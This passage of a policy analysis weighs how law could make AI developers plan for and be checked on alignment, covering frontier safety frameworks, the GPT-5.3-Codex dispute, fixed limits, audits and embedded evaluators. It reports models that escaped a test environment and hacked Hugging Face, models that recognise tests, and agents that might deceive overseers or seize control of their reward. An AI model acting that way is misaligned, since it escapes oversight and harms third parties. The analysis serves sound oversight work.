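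Reputation can change M in either direction. Announcing a repair might frighten customers or make them trust the company more. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after its November announcement, which suggests that a delay need not put investors off. But this was one morning's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks, and the announcement contained other news, including Amodei's proposals for regulation. It is also weak evidence of how investors would react if a regulator forced a delay after an audit found a flaw.

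The model also treats a company as a single decision-maker that cares only about money, but many of the people who would carry out a plan care about other things too. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Such employees might insist on an unprofitable audit or refuse to ignore its findings. They could also report a violation, which would raise the chance of detection and therefore both P1 and P2. Anthropic's policy promises staff protection from retaliation and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy, but the company can rewrite that policy.

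Finally, a company can't pay for harm greater than everything it owns. Suppose a flaw has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $5 billion, which justifies a $200 million repair. But if the developer is worth $100 billion, its expected liability is at most $100 million, so it will leave the flaw alone. Higher damages wouldn't change this. A duty to carry out the repair avoids the problem because the expected penalty only has to exceed the $200 million cost of the repair, and the regulator can impose it before anyone is hurt.

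## Step four: decide how specific the duty is and which fixed limits to add

A drafter has to decide how much detail to write into a duty to make a plan and carry it out, and whether to add fixed limits. The duty is weak if the statute only requires a developer to address misalignment, because almost any document will comply, while a statute that lists every test and safeguard leaves the developer little to plan.

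### What vague and detailed duties cost

Coglianese and Lazer compare two American chemical rules. The Massachusetts toxics law requires firms to evaluate "appropriate technologies, procedures and training programs", and the state's regulations add little more than a requirement to make a "good faith and reasonable effort". The federal Environmental Protection Agency's accident rule lists eight topics that a plant's operating instructions must cover, including emergency shutdown and equipment inspections. It also requires refresher training at least every three years.

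An inspector can check a plant's instructions against the federal list. Under the Massachusetts wording, both the inspector and the firm may be unsure which procedures count as "appropriate", so enforcement can become arbitrary. Coglianese and Lazer add that some inspectors may come to side with the firms and use the ambiguity in the firms' favour. But every added detail takes away some of the freedom that justified a planning duty, and a very prescriptive duty may also lose the cost savings. Coglianese and Lazer recommend an intermediate level of detail but give no formula for finding it.

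The same problem has already come up with AI. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several cases found by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises. In one, Google had committed to new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the older evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations. Gallagher suspects that the update ran on a new model, which Google announced a week later.

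A regulator enforcing Google's wording would have to argue about what "material" means. A rule requiring a new evaluation after any ten-point gain on that benchmark would avoid that argument, but only until the benchmark became too easy to be a useful measure of progress.

For alignment, a drafter can often avoid choosing between a vague duty and a rigid one by specifying what the developer must show instead of how to show it. "Test for deception" is too vague because one trivial test would satisfy it, while a list of 12 named tests is too rigid, and developers would train their models on them. A better duty might require the developer to test for deception by at least one method that does not rely on the model's written reasoning, and to give evidence that the method catches models deliberately trained to deceive. An inspector could check both requirements, and the developer could still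 invent a better test.

### Binding rules with non-binding guidance

Regulators often keep the binding rule general and publish the details as guidance. Under the Food and Drug Administration's fish guidance, a processor can follow the suggestions or prove that another method is equally safe. This gives small firms specific instructions to follow and lets inventive firms use their own methods if they do the supporting science.

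Coglianese and Lazer warn that inspectors and firms may start to treat the guidance as binding. This could happen quickly in AI, because a company's lawyers would probably prefer an outdated test on the official list to a better one they might have to defend.

The European Union's approach is close to this model, with a few binding paragraphs in Article 55 and a long voluntary Code. California and New York instead list general topics and let each developer fill in the details, which it must then follow. This gives developers a reason to be vague, because prosecutors can check a promise to pause training if a model passes a certain test much more easily than a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

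Someone other than the developers could write the details. Gallagher points to accounting, where an independent board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gallagher also reports an opposing view from the policy writer Dean Ball. Ball considers SB 53's lack of prescription arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a weaker objection to guidance that an expert body could revise every few months.

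### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, a dispute over one table entry showed how hard it can be to enforce a framework that the developer itself wrote.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A table lists the risks each threshold brings and the safeguards it requires. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" (heavy use within OpenAI), with no further condition attached.

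The column describing the risks does contain a condition. According to that column, a model that could bypass sandboxes and monitoring, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, might compromise OpenAI's ability to manage all other risks. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered the misalignment safeguards, that OpenAI had not put them in place, and that it had therefore broken SB 53 by departing from its own framework. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

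OpenAI had anticipated the objection in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

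The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The condition is missing from the column that sets out the safeguards. OpenAI's reading would also make the entry nearly redundant, because a separate table in the framework already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if an autonomous model has a High capability in any category. But OpenAI's reading is a plausible account of what the safeguards were for, since the only risk listed beside them that involves a model escaping control also mentions autonomy.

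The framework's appendix narrows the disagreement to the burden of proof. It lets OpenAI meet the misalignment requirement by establishing at least one of five claims, including that the model lacks the capability to act autonomously. So even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have complied by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to cause severe harm. On OpenAI's reading, it didn't have to show anything unless there was evidence that the model was autonomous.

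The burden of proof mattered because nobody had a good test for long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for it and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. A benchmark score may be some evidence of autonomy, but without a threshold nobody could determine from a score whether the safeguards applied. OpenAI told Nolan that its internal experts' judgement supported the proxy results.

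The other evidence was mixed. In simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 80% of scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. But when the security company Irregular asked the model to plan and execute a set of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, it solved none of them.

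OpenAI handled uncertainty about the two capabilities differently. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability. It couldn't rule out long-range autonomy with any robust test either, but it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. OpenAI monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and it conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for the safeguards report that the framework requires.

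A drafter could prevent this kind of dispute with a default rule. If a safeguard depends on a capability that the developer can't reliably test, the developer would have to assume the model has it. This would sometimes impose safeguards on harmless models, so the rule makes most sense for safeguards that are a small burden compared with the possible harm, such as monitoring that can stop an agent before it acts. A statute could also require courts to interpret ambiguous frameworks against the company that wrote them, as they often do with insurance contracts.

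### What officials did next

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Since then, no court or regulator appears to have decided whether OpenAI broke its framework.

Two disclosures by OpenAI in July 2026 made the question of autonomy more urgent. On 20 July, the company reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access to the model. OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

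At the Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a high-level goal.

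According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), several experts thought the July models had crossed the Critical threshold. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed that they had on a plain reading of the definition. But he acknowledged that "all severity levels" left room for dispute, since the attack might not have used the most severe kinds of flaw. OpenAI couldn't make that argument under the other definition of Critical, which doesn't mention severity, though it could still dispute what counts as novel or well-defended. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold and promised a technical report after its review.

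A coalition of 15 states then demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 16 November California sued the company over the attack. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. The cover page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair competition law can reach business practices that other statutes make unlawful, so OpenAI's framework could still be relevant to the case.

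### How specific developers' frameworks are

OpenAI's framework was more specific than most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

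The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 had on each criterion:

| Area | What the criteria look for | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks and modelling how they cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a maximum acceptable risk and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
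| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards in advance and checking that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Clear decision-makers, audits and independent oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

A regulator could therefore demand about three times as much as the typical framework contains while asking only for things that at least one developer has already promised. Companies could improve most in governance, where they can copy other industries, and least in risk analysis, where some of the science doesn't exist yet.

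The frameworks are weakest in areas that matter a lot for alignment. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. For loss of control, companies typically described research directions instead of safeguards. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools for companies than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

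These scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they did or how well they did it, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. The criteria also build on a proposal that one of the researchers co-wrote, and other experts might weight them differently. But a law that requires developers to follow their frameworks depends on what those documents contain.

Later versions have not clearly improved. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had already weakened commitments without clear justification. Anthropic then dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's separate SB 53 compliance document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

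OpenAI now has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under California law, while the older framework continues alongside it. The new document improves on the old one in some ways. It has three tiers for loss of control, based partly on whether a model can evade monitoring, and commits OpenAI to an annual assessment and a public record of material changes.

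But the new framework's tiers have fewer consequences. The highest cybersecurity tier repeats the old definition of Critical almost word for word, including "of all severity levels", but omits the instruction to halt development. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI also calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. If the new framework had been the only one in February, the Midas Project would have had no specific promise to accuse OpenAI of breaking.

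A statute can counter this by setting minimum contents for each framework. It could require the company to name a safeguard for every threshold, identify who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and specify what happens if no adequate test exists. The company would still choose the thresholds and safeguards.

### Adding fixed limits to a planning duty

American meat regulation shows how a fixed limit can support a planning duty. Alongside HACCP, the Department of Agriculture tests meat for *E. coli* and salmonella and sets performance standards for both. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the department did not consider the tests sufficient on their own, because they cover a limited number of samples and some meat has to leave the plant before the results arrive. The tests are more useful as a supplement, because if a plant with an impressive plan keeps failing salmonella tests,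 something is wrong with the plan or with how the plant carries it out.

In 2001 a federal appeals court limited this approach in *Supreme Beef Processors v. U.S. Department of Agriculture*. The court held that the salmonella standards exceeded the department's authority because they partly measured contamination already on the raw meat when it reached the plant. The legal arguments did not concern HACCP, so the ruling didn't affect the duty to plan.

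An alignment limit could face the same challenge. Many companies adapt models that someone else trained. If an adapted model fails a test of whether it uses forbidden credentials, the company could argue that the fault came with the original model. A legislature could block this argument by expressly authorizing an agency to set limits on the finished system, whatever the source of the fault. Or the agency could test the model before and after adaptation and hold the company responsible for the difference.

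The agency would also have to decide what happens when a developer exceeds a limit. Suppose it runs an agent through 1,000 secret scenarios that tempt it to use credentials it was told to leave alone, and the limit is five failures. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of staying within the limit depends on the agent's true failure rate:

| True failure rate | Chance of five failures or fewer |
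|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 62% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 2% | Less than 0.01% |

The test almost always catches an agent that fails 2% of the time. But an agent whose true failure rate is exactly 0.5%, which the limit appears to allow, would still exceed the limit in 38% of tests. An automatic ban would therefore be too harsh a response to one bad result. It would be fairer to make the developer find the cause, revise its plan and have the agent tested again, much as a meat plant must do when a batch comes out too cool. Repeated failures would justify stronger action.

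A limit also needs a clear scope. Unlike most frameworks, xAI's 2025 framework set a numerical limit: the company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding. It later released another model that scored 49%. That score may reflect a real improvement, but one would also expect a score just under the limit if a company trained or tested until it passed.

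Strict consequences can distort a developer's judgement as well as its training. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. A limit is safer if it relies on a count that someone outside the company can repeat.

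### Which parts to plan, measure or prescribe

If a drafter chooses an instrument separately for each part of the problem, as Coglianese and Lazer suggest, the earlier findings on measurement and on how long safeguards last lead to roughly this division for alignment:

| Part of the duty | Best instrument | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing agents from breaking explicit prohibitions in ordinary work | Performance standard, using secret scenarios | Failures are fairly common and leave clear traces |
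| Isolating test environments and keeping logs that agents can't edit | Technology standard | Engineers know how to do it, and the method depends little on how the model was trained |
| Reporting serious incidents | Required action with a deadline | A regulator can easily check whether a report arrived on time |
| Finding and reducing deception, sabotage and hidden aims | Planning duty | No reliable measure or proven technique exists, and methods change quickly |
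| Deciding whether a model has a capability that triggers safeguards | Planning duty with a default rule | Tests are weak, and the developer benefits from doubt |
| Training a model for a purpose that the legislature considers harmful | Prohibition | The developer already knows what it is doing, so more analysis would not help |

The prescribed techniques should be minimum requirements. The July attack began in a locked-down environment, and the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. A rule requiring isolation would not have been enough, so the developer's plan would also have to cover how to detect an escape and stop the agents. California alleges that OpenAI missed signs of the escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

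The planning duty still covers the hardest and most important part of the problem, so fixed limits can't replace it. But they remove some of the easiest ways to comply only on paper. For example, a developer can write a polished analysis of deception that no inspector can judge, but it will have a harder time explaining why its agents keep using passwords they were told not to use.

### The case for prohibition

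Some critics argue that planning and limits are both inadequate for the most dangerous systems, because the law should not allow anyone to build them. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) makes the strongest version of this argument, about agents that plan over long periods much more effectively than people can.

Suppose a developer trains such an agent to maximise a reward that people control. The people might withhold the reward, so a sufficiently capable agent has an incentive to deceive them or take control of the reward. Testing whether the agent would do this is dangerous if the test gives it a real opportunity to escape human control. If the test doesn't, the agent may recognise this and behave well until a real opportunity comes. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently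 capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to make them.

The argument has become stronger since 2024. Models now often identify situations as likely tests, which makes good results less informative, and in July 2026 a test became a real attack on another company. These systems were weaker than those Cohen and colleagues had in mind, and people regained control of them.

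Management-based regulation assumes that a company can revise its plan after a failure. A meat plant, for example, can find out what went wrong, withdraw the bad batch and try again. But if the first serious failure of an AI system were irreversible, nobody could revise the plan. A ban that applied to every company would also reduce the competitive pressure that makes each one reluctant to stop alone.

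Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a ban in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026). The bill has not become law. In November, Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

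Supporters of management-based regulation reply that a regulator must know in advance what to forbid before it can set a fixed prohibition. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is developing in more directions than even a well-informed regulator could map, and that rigid barriers can deprive society of useful inventions. They compare a complete ban on a technology to a roadblock and mention Italy, whose data protection regulator initially prohibited ChatGPT. They still want firm regulation, which they compare to a leash that lets AI move while a person keeps hold of it.

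The reply works well against a broad ban but less well against a narrow one. A broad list of precursor traits could easily cover useful systems that already exist, as Reason's headline claims the Sanders bill would. But a regulator can close off one direction in which AI might develop without mapping all of them. The EU's AI Act already forbids certain practices while leaving most AI to other rules. Coglianese and Crum also acknowledge that a leash protects people only if someone keeps a firm grip on it, and Cohen and colleagues worry about agents that could escape that grip.

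The two positions are therefore compatible if a legislature can define the forbidden class of system and recognise it before anyone builds it, which is difficult. Computing power is visible in advance but is a crude measure that would also catch safe systems. Capability tests are more precise, but a developer can run them only on a model that already exists, and the disputes over OpenAI's framework show that even a carefully written threshold leaves much room for argument. A ban would be most justified for a type of training that inspectors can recognise from the developer's code and computing records without judging the finished model.

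### Liability for harm

Liability is also an outcome-based rule, but it applies only after harm occurs, so the government doesn't have to define alignment or set a failure rate in advance. A court needs to establish what happened, who caused it and whether the law makes them pay. Liability can therefore cover failures that nobody thought to include in a plan or a test.

California's case against OpenAI shows the advantage. To prove that OpenAI broke its framework, the state might have to show that a model had long-range autonomy or could exploit flaws of "all severity levels". Its complaint can instead start from an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was entirely foreseeable. It still has to prove these allegations,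 but it doesn't have to establish what OpenAI meant by a table in its framework.

The state is seeking an injunction as well as money. An injunction could require OpenAI to change how it tests models, which would amount to a specific safety rule for one company.

But liability law may not fit AI well. In June 2026 Florida brought what its attorney general called the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of ignoring safety warnings and releasing a dangerous product (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* notes that product liability law developed for physical goods, while a chatbot's output varies with every conversation. A court can compare a faulty brake with the manufacturer's design, but it is harder to determine what a chatbot should have said, or whether a different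 answer would have prevented the harm.

A planning duty can make such cases easier to decide, because the plan records which risks the developer knew about and which precautions it considered reasonable. But this gives the developer another reason to write as little as possible. A legislature could reduce the problem by letting courts draw an unfavourable conclusion when a plan leaves out a risk that the developer's own tests had revealed, which would make omitting a known risk more dangerous for the developer than recording it.

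## Step five: decide who reviews the plan and checks the work

A planning duty works only if somebody can tell a good plan from a bad one. A drafter has to decide when that person reads the plan, who pays them, and what they may see inside the company.

### Approve the plan, file it or inspect it later

Coglianese and Lazer compare three arrangements. Under preapproval, a firm may not act on its plan until the regulator accepts it. Under filing, the firm submits its plan and the regulator keeps it without approving it. Under review after the fact, the regulator reads the plan during a routine inspection or after an accident. Canada requires preapproval of fish processors' HACCP plans, while the United States reviews them afterwards, apparently because its regulator had too little money to preapprove them.

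Current AI laws rely mainly on filing or publication, and on investigation if something goes wrong. Coglianese and Lazer give four factors that affect how early a regulator should get involved: how clear the criteria for a good plan are, how much of the planning the regulator needs to see, whether firms would benefit from its advice, and what resources it has.

The criteria for a good alignment plan are unclear, which is a reason to have officials review plans early. An official who had to approve OpenAI's framework could have asked whether its misalignment safeguards depended on long-range autonomy, and OpenAI would have had to answer before it had GPT-5.3-Codex ready to release. But an official who reads a plan early still lacks clear criteria for judging it. Someone who can't recognise a good test for deception will approve some bad ones, and the developer may cite the approval when victims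 sue. A statute that requires preapproval should therefore bar developers from using the approval as a defence.

Transparency is another reason to involve the regulator early. If the regulator agrees to the design of an audit before the developer runs it, the developer can't quietly drop the part that found an expensive flaw.

Advice is less obviously useful, but a regulator that could see inside several frontier developers could warn one about a failure it had found at another. Developers know more about their own models than any government does, but they can't see inside their rivals. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share such information directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had a similar view across companies when it studied the risks from AI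 agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

A later METR project gives a rough idea of the staff needed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews to study one question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If 12 developers each released six models a year, and every release needed a review of that size, there would be 72 reviews a year. One team could complete between four and five a year, so the work would need about 16 teams, or 40 people. Studying four questions per release would need about 160 people, and a government could afford either number.

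The delay is a bigger problem than the cost. If a developer released a model every two months and each review took eleven weeks, the next model would be ready before the regulator had finished reviewing the last one. Routine reviews might go faster, since METR was answering a new and difficult question.

Relying only on later review has the opposite problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after that date. If the models had been dangerous, the public would have learned of METR's disagreement too late.

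A regulator can avoid much of this by approving the company's plan instead of each model. Ball argues for regulating companies rather than models partly because developers now adjust a model's weights almost weekly. The regulator could approve each developer's plan once a year and let later changes take effect unless it objected within, say, 30 days. Developers could then release ordinary models without waiting. A model would need separate approval before release or heavy internal use if it crossed a danger threshold in the plan, or if its developer couldn't reliably show that it was below the threshold. With so few developers, this seems better than only requiring them to file their plans.

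### Inspectors who couldn't judge the plans

The US Department of Agriculture keeps inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it oversees. In 2000 and 2001 it reviewed 47 plants in depth, slightly less than 1% of the total, and found significant HACCP violations in 44. Forty-two of those plants had not completed their hazard analysis properly. Coglianese and Lazer take these figures from a 2002 report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office.

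If the department chose plants it already suspected, the rate across all plants would be lower. But these plants had defective plans even with government inspectors on site.

The inspectors could check whether workers were carrying out a plan, since it takes little training to see that someone recorded the oven temperature at ten o'clock. They could not judge whether the plan was any good, because noticing that it left out a hazard requires knowledge of microbiology. Officials at the two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas, and an alignment regulator working at that speed would still be reviewing plans for models that were no longer in use.

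Infrequent visits didn't work well either. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors once a year and usually looked at one product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still didn't comply.

How often inspectors should visit depends on what they need to see. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that inspectors be present almost continuously to check routine practices, which a firm may follow only while someone is watching, and visit occasionally to check expensive equipment. At an AI company, a reviewer would need to visit often to learn whether staff read the monitor's alerts or check a test environment's internet connection before each run. One visit might be enough to confirm that the company had built secure storage for its model weights.

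### What an alignment reviewer would need

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses too much. Serious risks can arise while the developer is using the model internally, and they can depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy in use. The model may also recognise the test. According to Apollo, final testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations itself, but July's events support the conclusion.

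A reviewer would therefore need versions of the model saved at different stages of training, its training data and grading rules, its unedited written reasoning, and the monitoring logs. They would also need to talk freely to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR, 2026).

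Reviewers need skill to make use of their access. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, similarly stresses evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. A regulator could test a reviewer's skill directly by having researchers train five models to deceive and five similar models not to, then asking the reviewer to sort them without saying how many there were of each. Someone guessing at random would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. A reviewer who failed should not certify anyone, though passing would not guarantee that they could catch deception that arose naturally.

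Getting enough computing power is also an obstacle, because some tests require retraining a model many times, as Højmark and colleagues did. A government can't easily run these tests on its own machines, because moving a model's weights out of the company creates a security risk. So the law would have to require the developer to supply a fixed amount of computing power for tests the reviewer chooses. Reviewers now depend on agreements with developers. METR, for example, used free computing from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

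No public body clearly has everything on this list. AISI has shown the necessary skill, for example by rerunning the Mythos 5 exercise in simulation, but it has generally relied on companies' cooperation for access. The European Commission has strong legal powers but has only begun to use them. California divides the work between its emergency services office and its Attorney General, who accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. Neither office specialises in alignment.

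New York's new office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department knows how to examine a company from the inside, but the office will still have to hire people who can evaluate tests for deception. Otherwise its staff could end up like the meat inspectors, with the right to enter a company but no way to tell whether its plan is sound.

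### Auditors chosen and paid by the developer

A state that lacks experts could require developers to hire outside auditors. Massachusetts does something similar by requiring a state-authorised planner to certify each toxics plan. Coglianese and Lazer argue that specialists can spread their knowledge over many clients and supplement the government's limited staff. They also suggest that if audits are voluntary, the regulator might use a firm's refusal to decide where to look first.

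But the firm's interests already differ from the public's, and the auditor's may too, because an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The regulator must therefore find out whether the firm broke the rules and, if it did, whether the auditor should have noticed.

This incentive can be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor expects $10 million of future work from a developer and would lose it by reporting a serious flaw. If the regulator has a 5% chance of discovering a false clean report, the penalty must exceed $200 million to make honest reporting the better financial choice. If the regulator rechecks enough audits to raise that chance to 20%, a penalty just over $50 million is enough. If the regulator chooses the auditor and pays a fixed fee, the auditor no longer loses work by reporting a flaw, so even a small penalty is enough.

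*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial of very similar changes in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat already required highly polluting plants to have environmental audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of the 473 plants in the trial, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technical staff to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

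Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut it the most.

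This is strong evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor affects both the report and what the firm does afterwards. The trial changed several things together, so it can't cleanly separate the effect of random assignment from that of repeated measurements. The method would also be harder to apply to alignment. A second team can put another probe in a chimney and compare the number with the limit. It can also repeat a count of how often an agent uses forbidden passwords, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is hiding its aims. For those judgements, tests with deliberately flawed models are probably the nearest substitute for a repeat measurement.

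Ball proposes a system closer to the old Gujarat arrangement. Private bodies authorised and overseen by government would certify developers that chose to take part, and would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom and argues that competition would reveal which approaches work. Judging from Gujarat, those safeguards would have to be strong if developers could choose their certifier. The lawsuit protection also fits alignment poorly, because it covers misuse by customers, while misalignment harms people through the model's own behaviour.

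Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has published an independence standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't stop an evaluator from worrying that a harsh report will end its access to frontier models, and a nonprofit that depends on that access may want to keep it as much as a commercial auditor wants its next contract.

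There is still no agreed way to pay for this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges this and announces that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity, which could train many more evaluators. But the money would come from a company under evaluation and a consultancy that earns money by helping businesses use AI. A levy on all large developers, paid into a fund that the regulator controls, would be closer to what worked in Gujarat.

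### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have recently let outside evaluators work inside the company. In September 2026 Amodei promised them "employee-like access" and compared the idea to supervisors stationed in banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The two arrangements differ considerably:

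| | METR at Anthropic | Outside assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is involved | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Broad risk assessments | Set topics for each organisation |
| Duration | Promised as ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Selected models and records, with limits on conversations with staff |
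| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave the METR team company hardware and office space. The company's lack of a veto matters, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, made it the headline. But a company that can't block a report can still remove much of what supports it.

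In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first major report under close access, METR says Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's word for the conclusions. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it did so. It also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which counts against the fear that access had made it timid.

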